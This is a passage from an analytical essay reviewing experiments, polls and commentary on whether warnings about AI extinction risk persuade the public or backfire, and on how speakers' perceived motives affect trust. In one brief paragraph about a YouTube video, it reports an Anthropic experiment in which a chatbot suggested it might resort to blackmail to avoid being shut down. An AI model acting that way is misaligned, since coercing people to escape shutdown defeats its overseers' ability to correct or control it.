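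*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), a later preregistered experiment, found a similar gap between feeling and action. Reading letters that AI had written as if from the future stirred people's emotions but didn't make them do more about the climate. A letter from a future child worked no better than one from a generic future person.

People may also be poor judges of which tone will move them. For *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) worked with the British branch of Extinction Rebellion to test Facebook advertisements on over 350,000 people in three cities. People had told the researchers that gentle, polite messages would motivate them, but according to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, the opposite was true. The most successful advertisements combined an urgent instruction with pictures of the effects of climate change.

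This result is some evidence against the idea, drawn from research on reactance, that a softer message is always safer. However, a trial of advertisements is a poor way to look for backfire. Someone who resented an order from Extinction Rebellion would probably have scrolled past it, just like someone who didn't care, so researchers couldn't use clicks to tell the two apart.

### Fearful, hopeful and mixed warnings about AI

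The experiment that most directly compares emotional appeals in warnings about AI comes from a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. Its author, Johanna, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or join a control group. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and could cause a catastrophe if people misused it or lost control of it. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

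The fearful article raised people's sense of the risk most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of those who read the fearful article gave existential risk a 7, compared with 2% of the control group. Readers of the fearful article were also only a third as likely as the control group to give it a 1. This is good evidence against widespread backfire, because if the article had made many doubters more doubtful, the lowest answer should have become more common.

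Readers also found the fearful article less credible, which partly offset the effect of the fear. A campaigner who wants to alarm people as much as possible might accept the loss of credibility, but one who expects to speak to the same people again might not.

To measure support for regulation, Johanna asked whether people would support a federal agency for AI similar to the one that approves drugs. Support was higher in all three groups that read an article than in the control group. The differences between the three articles weren't statistically significant, although support was highest among those who read the hopeful one and, according to an automatic summary posted under the results, hope created greater support for regulation. With about 300 people per group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.23 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed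 a smaller advantage for either fear or hope.

People who felt more fear were more likely to support regulation, and so were people who thought regulation would be effective. The hopeful article told people that something could be done, which may explain why it raised support for regulation so well while causing less fear. But the fearful article did most to raise support for a six-month pause in some AI development, and people who felt more hopeful were less likely to want a pause. Advocates of a halt could therefore weaken their case by ending with optimism about current safety work.

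Both the fearful and the hopeful articles made people slightly more likely to say that in the next six months they would look for more information or start a conversation about the risks. Nobody checked whether the conversations took place.

The experiment can't fully separate tone from content. The hopeful article described efforts to reduce the risk and the fearful one didn't, so a calm description of those efforts might have had the same effect. The experiment also used only one article of each kind, and as a member of the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning organisation, pointed out, some other difference between them may explain the results. Johanna admitted to testing too many things without firm hypotheses and to making "a bit of a mess" of the statistics. We can be more confident that all three articles increased support for regulation than about why they did, because random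 assignment supports the comparison with the control group but not the links between people's emotions and their opinions.

### Changing the wording alone

An experiment by Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, better separates style from content. They made two versions of articles about chatbots and recommendation systems. One version used human terms, such as saying that nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do". The other said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. Randomly chosen people read one version and answered questions before and afterwards about jobs, human control and other subjects.

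Describing AI in human terms made very little difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured little or no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. This isn't quite a test of tone, since a speaker can use human terms for AI while being calm, frightened or rude. But it is a reason to doubt that advocates need to worry much about saying that an AI "wants" something.

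Another 97 people in the same study read three articles about catastrophic risks, which Hou and colleagues called the "Doomsday" packet. Afterwards they had a much less favourable view of AI's effect on society. The Bayes factor for this change was about 147,000, meaning the answers were that many times more likely if views had changed than if they hadn't. They also became less confident that safety testing works.

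But the evidence was inconclusive on whether readers became more worried about humans losing control of AI, which is the belief most advocates would want such articles to change. The questions about control and testing also differed before and after the reading, which may partly explain the fall in confidence in testing.

If the fall is real, a frightening article could persuade readers both that AI is dangerous and that the proposed remedy is useless. That would be a problem for campaigners, because Johanna found that people were more willing to support regulation if they expected it to work. Compulsory testing is among the most popular proposals, but Hou and colleagues didn't ask whether support for it fell, so nobody knows whether the two effects would cancel out.

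### Arguments shown with counterarguments

The best-known case of a warning that seemed to backfire comes from four small polls by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI. The group describes them in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered, then read one of several arguments and estimated it again.

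At first, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the people who saw them, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. If those who changed were equally likely to raise or lower their estimates, a split at least this uneven would happen only about once in 80 tries. Many who lowered their estimates also called the argument fairly compelling. The four polls had about 570 participants, but this result comes from only 40 of them.

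In the main poll, 500 people saw the arguments without counterarguments. This time, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% left them unchanged. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points for the real arguments.

For the first result, people read both a case for worrying and a case against it, and the case against had more influence. The result therefore doesn't show that a warning backfires on its own. It does suggest that experiments with one-sided articles exaggerate the effect of warnings in public, where journalists quote sceptics and people argue in the comments. One reader suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, which might cancel out the counterargument's effect, but AI Impacts didn't test this.

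Even the 15% who moved down in the main poll may not have reacted against what they read, since people often give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice. In this poll, people who answered with a slider moved more in both directions than people who typed a number or chose a range, probably because a slider is hard to put back in exactly the same place.

To see how much of the change in people's estimates was due to the arguments, AI Impacts included a fake one. It was introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it only claimed that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the 11 arguments, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates, so changes in estimates were a slightly better guide to an argument's quality than ratings. However, there were only about 45 people per argument, too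 few to rank the arguments reliably.

The argument that experts are worried did worst at raising participants' estimates of the chance of extinction. This fits with Engagious's first round of tests, in which conservatives responded poorly to warnings from heads of AI companies. A commenter suggested a simpler explanation. The argument gave 5% as an example of the chance that experts assign to extinction, while participants' own estimates averaged 24%. Someone who lowered their estimate towards 5% may have trusted the experts completely. This could still count as backfire, but the speaker could avoid it by leaving out the number or choosing a different one.

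### Asking people whether they have changed their minds

Earlier studies of warnings often had no control group. In Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary*, published in 2023, 500 Americans and Dutch people answered questions before and after reading an article or watching a video. The material included a video of Elon Musk's warnings and a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

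The Existential Risk Observatory also asked people to list events that could cause extinction. On average, 40% mentioned AI for the first time or ranked it higher after the article or video. Most people would probably think of any danger more readily after reading about it or watching a film about it. The measure also couldn't detect backfire, because it counted anyone who ranked AI lower as showing no effect. The average estimate is more informative because decreases would have lowered it, but participants may have guessed what answer the researchers hoped for.

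These effects may also be out of date. A member of the organisation said it had asked people to list three possible causes of extinction, and more than 90% didn't mention AI or robots. By 2026 far more people had heard the argument, so a video like Musk's would have told fewer viewers anything new.

A more recent pilot study, Noah Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach*, reports a larger effect, but its evidence is even weaker. Wilson gave 100 people one of four short texts about AI risk, then asked whether it had affected their concern, and 79% said they were more concerned. Participants spent an average of three minutes on the whole survey. Wilson concluded that public opinion on AI risk is "highly tractable", meaning easy to influence.

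Twenty of the 100 participants were friends and family, who may have wanted to be encouraging. The answer scale also favoured an increase, with three options for becoming more concerned (slightly, moderately and much), one for no change and one for becoming less concerned. If people had picked an answer at random, 60% would have said they were more concerned. Wilson scored the five answers from −1 to +3, so random answers would have averaged +1, compared with the actual average of +1.5.

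Asking people whether a text changed their minds can also produce different results from comparing their answers before and after it. The table shows how much the results vary. It includes a public event at Harvard where attendees gave their estimates before and after hearing Nate Soares speak.

| Study | Measure | Participants | Up | Same | Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, with counterarguments | Estimates before and after | 40 | 18% | 30% | 53% |
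| AI Impacts, main poll | Estimates before and after | 500 | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Harvard event | Estimates before and after | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% |
| Wilson | One question about change | 100 | 79% | 19% | 2% |

The texts and audiences differed, so the measure can't explain all the variation. But someone who says "that made me slightly more concerned" may only mean that the text was about something concerning. A control group that read about, say, AI and music would have helped. If half of that group had also said they were more concerned, the 79% would be much less impressive.

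The pilot also can't show which text was best. A story about a gradual loss of control scored 1.88 and an explanation of why an AI might take its goals too literally scored 1.24, but with 25 people per text, Wilson found no significant difference among the four texts.

### Newcomers and experts

The Harvard event comes closest to testing the plain speech that Soares recommends. In March 2026 he gave a 13-minute talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments from other academics and people who work on AI safety, and the audience asked more questions. Kestin and Soares (2026) reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

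About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered both surveys. These 89 estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies went largely unimpeded, and their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended on how much they had already heard about the arguments.

| Prior familiarity | People | Up | Same | Down | Average change, in points |
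|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject before. People who were familiar with it didn't start with significantly higher estimates, so a lack of room to go up doesn't explain why their estimates didn't move. They had probably heard most of the arguments already. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have engaged better with the counterarguments, but the fall among experts comes from two people. If each had been equally likely to go up or down, there would have been a one-in-four chance of both going down.

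Kestin's questions didn't cause a reversal like the one AI Impacts saw when it listed counterarguments, perhaps because Soares could answer them, as the reader of the AI Impacts polls had suggested. But people who attend an evening event about a book with that title are unusually interested in the danger. Even before the event, 93% of them agreed with the 2023 extinction statement, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Only four of the 89 were undergraduates.

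The design could also exaggerate the effect. There was no control group, the speaker helped write the paper, and people who disliked the talk may have been less likely to fill in the second survey. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, when someone impressed by the talk might have realised how little they had known. So the event shows that an interested newcomer can hear a very blunt claim, along with objections to it, and become more worried. It is little evidence of how a hostile audience would respond.

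In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested a more sceptical audience of 111 people with training or professional experience in AI. Unlike the self-described experts at Harvard, many were unfamiliar with the arguments about extinction. 63% knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to seek things like self-preservation. Before reading anything, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI were generally overstated.

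Field randomly assigned each participant one of four texts. One was a summary of the danger by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook. Another was an older essay by Bill Joy about dangerous technologies in general, and a third was a dramatic scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The baseline was a *WIRED* article about misuse of AI that didn't mention extinction.

Respondents' views shifted slightly towards concern afterwards, but the shift was too weak to show that the texts had any effect. Field suggests that experts may be defensive and find it hard to change their views, but the experiment was too small to support that. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per text, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more between two texts. That is more than six times the effect that threatening language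 had on perceived pressure in the organ donation study. Experts could therefore have changed their views as much as most audiences do without Field detecting it.

The experts did react somewhat differently to the texts, and rated Russell's the most plausible and convincing. When Field asked what was wrong with the readings, several complained about people who extend trend lines into the future, and one dismissed a text as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Explaining the evidence might convince engineers better than telling a vivid story. The story about a gradual loss of control scored highest in Wilson's pilot, so what works with the public may annoy experts, but both studies are too small to establish this.

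Field also found that people who knew more about AI safety were more worried, and concluded that some scepticism may come from a lack of familiarity. But the link is weak, as familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought the risks were overstated. Some of the people who knew more may have read about the subject because they were already worried.

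### Whether warnings about AI have backfired

No study has shown that a warning about AI made people less worried on average than a control group that heard nothing. The fearful article in the Oxford experiment raised perceived risk, and so did the extinction headlines that Hoes and Gilardi tested. The clearest drop in concern came when AI Impacts put the opposing case on the same page as the warning. People who avoid mentioning extinction because they expect it to make the public more complacent have very little evidence for that expectation.

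One national comparison seems less favorable to the warnings. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, Seismic Foundation surveys show that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, even though people were talking more about existential risk. Other events, or differences in wording or samples, could explain part of the fall. The fall is also hard to reconcile with the widespread concern about human survival in the Quinnipiac poll of September 2026.

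Hearing the arguments didn't reduce support for regulation either, at least in the Oxford experiment. Evidence about whether people act is weaker. Social Change Lab had British adults read about different harms from AI and scored each harm on how far it mobilised them. Environmental harms scored 100 and extinction scored 14, the lowest of all, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. As in the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, ranking last doesn't show that reading about extinction made people less willing to act.

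The same trial complicates the Oxford finding that fear and hope both make people more inclined to get involved, because anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Johanna asked only about intentions, whereas the trial gave participants a real petition for AI regulation, which more than a quarter signed. Both findings may well hold, since fear could make people plan to read more about AI without making them sign a petition. The British trial has no representative American equivalent, though Social Change Lab had hoped to run a similar experiment in the United States, according to Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*.

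All of these AI studies measured people's views soon after they read or heard the warning. The Existential Risk Observatory cited earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects last, but didn't survey its own participants again. If half of the increase it measured had faded, the average estimate would still have been higher than before, at about 17%. Nobody has tested what happens after dozens of warnings over several years, when listeners may have tired of the subject or noticed that earlier predictions were wrong. The fearful article's lower credibility could matter more in that situation than after a single reading.

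Backfire among particular kinds of people also remains possible. If a third of the people in the Oxford experiment were Republicans, each experimental group had about 100 of them. The experiment would then have had an 80% chance of detecting a backfire among Republicans only if the effect was at least 0.4 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller one.

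## Whether the speakers seem condescending, self-interested or hungry for status

In most of those experiments, people read a text on a screen and had little sense of who was behind it. Outside the laboratory, listeners may object to the person giving a warning before they consider the argument. They may feel that the speaker looks down on them, profits from their fear, or wants to look clever or important. Critics often treat these complaints as one, but a speaker has to answer each differently. Someone who seems condescending can ask listeners what they think. Someone whose income depends on AI would have to disclose the money or give it up, though giving it up publicly can look like a bid for admiration.

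### Condescension

One of the most detailed accounts of condescension comes from a reader of a long essay that Yudkowsky published in 2021. The essay attacked attempts to predict when human-level AI would arrive by comparing computers with biology. Yudkowsky wrote it partly as a dialogue in which his opponents come off badly, and he acknowledged that it sounded condescending. The reader thought he had something important to say, but struggled to finish the essay and found it hard to take the ideas as seriously as they felt they should.

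Asked why, the reader gave a half-formed argument that they didn't endorse. It was that so many smart, careful people were unlikely to have made mistakes as stupid as the essay alleged, and the author was more likely to be misrepresenting them. If so, he was biased or reasoning badly, and his other claims deserved less trust too. Besides losing a speaker goodwill, contempt may therefore lead listeners to doubt the speaker's judgement. A second reader, who enjoyed Yudkowsky's writing, also felt that he was attacking a straw man.

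The first reader added that other people had reported especially liking polemical writing, and that it might be the most effective way to write such a piece. Someone else said the tone made the essay more entertaining and so easier to read. Another defended the condescension as useful information about how Yudkowsky thinks, but admitted it was "super annoying".

These people all discussed the essay on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky founded, so they had more patience with him than most strangers would. Readers who gave up after the first insult probably didn't comment. One participant argued that at some point the tone of such an essay must do more harm than its content does good, but knew of no rigorous way to find that point. Nobody measured whether readers' beliefs changed, so the evidence on both sides is anecdotal.

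A speaker can seem superior without being harsh. The commenter whose embarrassment made them sound like an "intellectual smartass" had heard this from others too, and said that talking this way rarely if ever got a positive response. Perhaps listeners take embarrassment as a sign that the speaker doesn't expect them to understand.

Jargon can have a similar effect. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes a talk in which Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who runs the non-profit Palisade Research, told a group of video makers that words like "mesa-optimizers" (AI systems that develop goals of their own during training) mean nothing to most people. He had learned to talk about extinction by introducing himself to strangers in bars, airports and Ubers. When he tells them "I think we might all die", he said, they ask to hear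 more. Unlike readers of a 2021 essay, though, these strangers can ask questions or change the subject.

### What machine-learning researchers disliked in 2022

Condescension wasn't among the main complaints in an early study of a more expert audience. Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, gave eight introductions to AI safety to about 28 researchers, chosen at random from authors at three machine-learning conferences. The researchers rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Essays by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, ranked highest, and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on AI that seeks power ranked lowest.

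The researchers wanted to hear from people who worked on AI and to see empirical evidence. Several disliked philosophical arguments, speculation, and a focus on fear or existential risk. Some may have felt that outsiders were lecturing them, but the recurring criticisms in Gates and Burns's summary are about who was speaking and what they said, not rudeness.

The ranking is shaky. Participants gave Steinhardt's essays an average of 5.7 for liking and the runner-up 5.4, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 29% of the time. Everyone got the texts in the same order, with the authors' names attached, and the runner-up was a talk by Gates, who was running the study. As a commenter pointed out, the two least popular pieces may also have been the most direct about existential risk, and nobody asked participants which piece had changed their minds. The study also came before the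 2023 statement, so researchers might respond differently now that Hinton and Bengio have signed it.

Another commenter saw something close to condescension in the project itself, which they thought took for granted that the arguments were right and only the framing needed work. They found it "suspicious how little intellectual credit" outside researchers got. Someone replied that the researchers might simply have different goals, because a selfish person could rationally work on AI even if the risk was high. That reply would do little to make a machine-learning researcher feel more respected. To answer the complaint, the speaker would have to treat the objections as possibly correct, not just use politer wording.

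### Warnings as marketing

Jacob Coxon expected people to question his motives. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote in his resignation post. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, replied in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that such warnings are part of the sales pitch "intentional or not". He isn't accusing Coxon of lying, since a sincere warning can still help to sell the product. He joked that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle your work emails. OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering stock market flotations that could value them at around a trillion dollars, and investors at that price want the most powerful technology in history.

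Harsher critics said that the warnings serve the AI companies' own interests. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argued that when insiders warn of extinction, they mean that their work is of the highest importance and demands unprecedented investment. Marx's *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) argued that the stories impress investors and distract from the environmental damage that the companies do. On the right, David Marcus's Fox News column *Big Tech invented AI doomsday to duck real life problems* (2026) accused the companies of avoiding questions about social media addiction and about Section 230, the law that protects American websites from liability for what their users post.

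Critics call this kind of publicity "criti-hype", exaggerated criticism of a technology that makes it sound more powerful. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) compares the warnings with other predictions from technology leaders, such as Bill Gates's promise in 2004 that spam would be gone within two years. Jones worries that people will stop believing any of these claims. His essay appeared on the website of Pull the Plug, which marched through London with PauseAI earlier in the year. People who protest together against AI companies therefore don't necessarily trust each other's warnings.

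The marketing theory explains some speakers better than others. A company that is about to sell shares gains if investors think its product is extraordinarily powerful. But MIRI has no AI to sell and wants everyone to stop building it, and Coxon gave up his equity. Even for the companies, frightening messages could lead to laws that cost them money. Their business has grown through years of warnings, but it might have grown anyway. A researcher could test whether the warnings helped by describing the same product to investors as either capable or both capable and dangerous, and comparing how much money each description attracts, but nobody seems to have done so.

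*On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, supports the idea that listeners take a speaker's interests into account. People read arguments about how much power prosecutors should have, attributed to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal had little influence when he argued that prosecutors should have less power, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued, against his own interest, that they should have more. By that logic, an employee who resigns and gives up a fortune should be more convincing than a chief executive who gives the same warning about AI.

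Giving up the equity made it harder to accuse Coxon of wanting money, but critics still attacked his character. Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, describes false claims about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic, and a thread that called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks talk of extinction by 2030 is absurd, so he had no reason to protect the message, but he defended Coxon as a witness to what people inside the companies believe.

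### Regulatory capture and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Critics also accuse the companies of wanting rules that would hurt their competitors. In *David Sacks* (2025), an interview by the venture capital firm a16z, the hosts and Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, discussed a "regulatory capture playbook" that certain AI companies were following. Vance made a similar accusation in his remark about a "Trojan horse". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and others have said that the regulation safety advocates want would favour Anthropic, whose early investors included major donors to AI safety. Anthropic has answered that good governance requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself.

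That reply doesn't fully answer the charge, because a rule can apply to every company and still be easier for a rich one to follow. Advocates can address this by proposing a rule that covers only the largest developers. Small competitors would then have little to complain about, whatever the advocates' motives.

In November 2025 Sacks also accused people outside the companies, blaming Americans' distrust of AI on what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, explains that Sacks was drawing on work by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of organisations that favour strict rules or a moratorium. Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to a few donors connected with effective altruism, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn. By her count, these donors have spent more than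 $1 billion on studying or reducing existential risk from AI. She calls the movement "top down" rather than grassroots.

Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's foundation, replied that AI has enormous potential and unprecedented risks, and that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on both. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, described the organisations as more fragmented and less sinister than Sacks thinks. He also argued that people shouldn't doubt a danger just because some wealthy people believe in it.

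The billionaires did make the donations, but Sacks's explanation of public opinion is weak. He pointed out that 83% of people surveyed in China thought the benefits of AI outweighed the harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in their press, their economies and how freely people can criticise a technology that the government promotes, so the gap doesn't show what the donations did. Adelstein made the better point that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs rather than extinction, which is the danger those billionaires talk about. If the donors had bought American public opinion, extinction should have ranked much higher in Trippenbach and colleagues' message test.

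Most of the money also went to persuading elite institutions, on which donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Advocates only recently made a serious attempt to reach the public. Sacks has interests of his own, as a venture capitalist who launched a political fund focused on AI after leaving his White House post.

The marketing charge is hard to combine with Sacks's charge. The marketing charge is that companies exaggerate how powerful AI is in order to attract money, while Sacks's is that outsiders exaggerate its dangers and turn the public against those companies. An advocate who publishes a list of donors partly answers Sacks, but does not answer someone who thinks the whole subject is an advertisement for Anthropic.

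### Paid influencers

Advocates gave their critics better evidence when they began paying people to make videos. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer described the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme that required creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI, had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

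Paying creators has brought ControlAI, a British campaign group, a much larger audience than its own YouTube channel has. The channel's videos drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a creator drew 1.6 million, about 200 times as many. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of *SciShow*, the popular science channel run by Hank Green, which drew 1.8 million. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, said there was a "massive awareness gap" and that creators are a big part of how the public now gets its information.

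A sponsored video can still be accurate, and its creator may not agree with the sponsor. Green said he wanted to show his viewers a range of views, and that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Some of the sponsored videos never mention the most extreme predictions. But viewers who learn about the payment afterwards may wonder which of the creator's other opinions were paid for. Naming the sponsor at the start partly addresses this, though viewers still have to trust that the creator is independent.

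Creators also have a financial interest in alarm, because frightening videos attract viewers. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video initially flopped. He then replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, using a detail from Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. A sceptic could call that sensationalism, though Spartz could reply that the detail was true.

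Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, denied that safety advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies. But he complained that many of them are "too cozy with AI companies" and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt those companies much. This gives advocates a reason to keep some distance from the industry even if their warnings aren't meant to help it.

### Wanting to look good or clever

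The philosophers Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke define moral grandstanding as the use of moral talk to seek status. They worked with Joshua Grubbs and other psychologists on *Moral grandstanding in public discourse* (2019), which turned the idea into a questionnaire and tested it in six studies with several thousand Americans. Participants answered questions about their own reasons for sharing moral and political beliefs, such as winning respect or making opponents feel bad. Those who admitted to more of these motives also had more status-seeking personalities and reported more moral and political conflict in their lives.

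The researchers asked speakers about their motives but did not study whether listeners can spot a grandstander or believe one less, so an advocate can learn little about audiences from this work. A sincere person and a vain one could also post the same warning, and someone might both fear for their children and enjoy the attention.

Research on vegetarians comes closer to explaining how listeners react. For *Do-Gooder Derogation* (2012), Julia Minson and Benoît Monin asked meat eaters what words they associated with vegetarians, and 47% came up with something negative. People who expected vegetarians to feel morally superior gave more negative words. In a second experiment, all the meat eaters answered the same questions, but some rated vegetarians before imagining how vegetarians would judge them, and others rated them afterwards. The second group gave lower ratings. People can therefore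 resent a reproach they expect, even when nobody has said anything to them.

The reproach seems to matter most to people who have done the thing being criticized. In one experiment in *The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (2008), by Monin, Pamela Sawyer and Matthew Marquez, participants who had gone along with a racist task disliked a person who refused to do it, but those who had only watched did not. In another experiment, the dislike disappeared when participants first described a trait or value that was important to them, presumably because they then felt less need to defend themselves.

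Most people eat meat every day, but hardly anyone builds advanced AI. If the comparison holds, Coxon's accusation that companies were gambling with people's lives should have annoyed his former colleagues much more than the public, who were bystanders. Evan Hubinger's public support shows that not every colleague reacted that way. People who rely on chatbots might also feel judged, especially if a speaker tells them to stop. Minson and Monin measured meat eaters' opinions of vegetarians, not their beliefs about animals, and a person could find Coxon self-righteous and still conclude that he was right.

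Speakers can also seem to want to look clever, which is different from wanting to look virtuous. One LessWrong user skips anything written like Yudkowsky's 2021 essay because they see it as an attempt to manipulate them into believing the writer is "hypercompetent". Someone else suggested that readers might be reacting to an apparent threat to the status hierarchy, whether or not Yudkowsky was just stating his beliefs honestly. The reader who had found the essay so hard to finish instead attributed the reaction to doubts about his reasoning. Accusing a critic of envy is also risky because it condescends to them.

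### How often people raise these complaints

Columnists and forum users accuse people who warn about AI of condescension, self-interest and status-seeking, but they are a poor guide to how common these complaints are. The best evidence on ordinary people comes from Rethink Priorities, which analyzed why some Americans disagreed with the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk. It recruited 1,101 people online, asked whether they agreed with the statement and why, and sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed into categories. A comment could fall into more than one category.

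| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

Rethink Priorities' list of reasons has no heading for arrogance, greed or attention-seeking, though it includes a reason that only two people gave. If none of the 342 people mentioned the speakers' motives or manner, the share of similar people who would do so is probably below about 1% (by the standard rule of thumb of dividing three by the sample size). Many people instead objected to putting AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, or asked about climate change. Younger people were more likely than older people to say that other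 priorities mattered more (43.3% compared with 27.8%).

That doesn't quite show that the complaints are rare. The participants were responding to a single dry sentence, with no tone of voice to dislike. Rethink Priorities also warned that people may not know the real reasons for their opinions and may invent respectable ones afterwards. For example, someone who can't stand technology executives might write that climate change is more urgent. A campaigner could then answer the stated objection perfectly without changing that person's mind.

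One reader of the analysis suspected such a hidden reason. They thought people mainly ask whether others like them are worried, so the "nerdy white men" who do most of the warning put many people off. David Moss of Rethink Priorities replied that the available evidence seemed to suggest the opposite. In the organization's surveys, women were more supportive than men of regulating AI and pausing its development, and more likely to expect harm from it.

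Moss's evidence counts against the idea that male speakers have left women indifferent to AI risk, but it doesn't rule out that women would worry more if they heard about it from other women. Moss agreed that an experiment on this would be relatively straightforward. Some advocates have recruited women without waiting for one. The dozen or so Frame fellows included seven women, among them Janet Oganah, a Kenyan-born creator who mostly talks about AI and work and whose audience is about 70% female. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer, she thinks her followers might not otherwise hear from people in AI safety. That is a good reason to invite her, even if her followers would have believed the same message from a nerdy white man.

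### Whom people trust about AI danger

Many people distrust AI companies. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, including 45% who had none. Only 3% trusted them a lot. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported that three in five people in Britain were not fans of the AI giants. When an AI interviewer talked to Americans for YouGov, 32% brought up corporate responsibility, a topic that included concerns about profit motives.

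Many people who distrust the companies also worry about AI. Quinnipiac's 74% and the 73% who were concerned that AI might threaten human survival come from the same poll, so the two groups must overlap by at least 47% of all adults (74 + 73 − 100). Some of those people may be worried because they distrust the companies. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Most listeners already agree with a speaker who says "these companies can't be trusted with this," but a speaker who says "even the companies admit it" is citing a source they distrust.

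When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked American adults whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety, AI researchers at universities were among the most trusted sources, along with international bodies, AI researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. One in five people trusted nobody. The institute is itself a non-profit that campaigns on AI, so it had an interest in some of these answers. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked 2,519 Americans about scientists and the public interest and found that trust in scientists varied by party, although AI itself was not a polarised issue in that survey.

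People who say they trust professors may not change their minds when one warns them. Appeals to worried experts did badly in AI Impacts' main poll, and warnings from company heads did badly with the conservatives in Engagious's focus groups, though the messenger may not be the reason for either result.

No published experiment seems to have given people the same warning about extinction and varied only who delivered it. Such an experiment could test each complaint separately by changing one detail at a time. Some participants would learn that the speaker owned shares in an AI company, others would learn that the speaker had given them up, and others would read a version with one contemptuous sentence added. The researcher would have to measure belief in the danger as well as liking for the speaker, since neither the anecdotes about Yudkowsky nor the research on vegetarians shows how often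 disliking a messenger leads people to disbelieve the warning.

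## Whether to condemn the people who build AI

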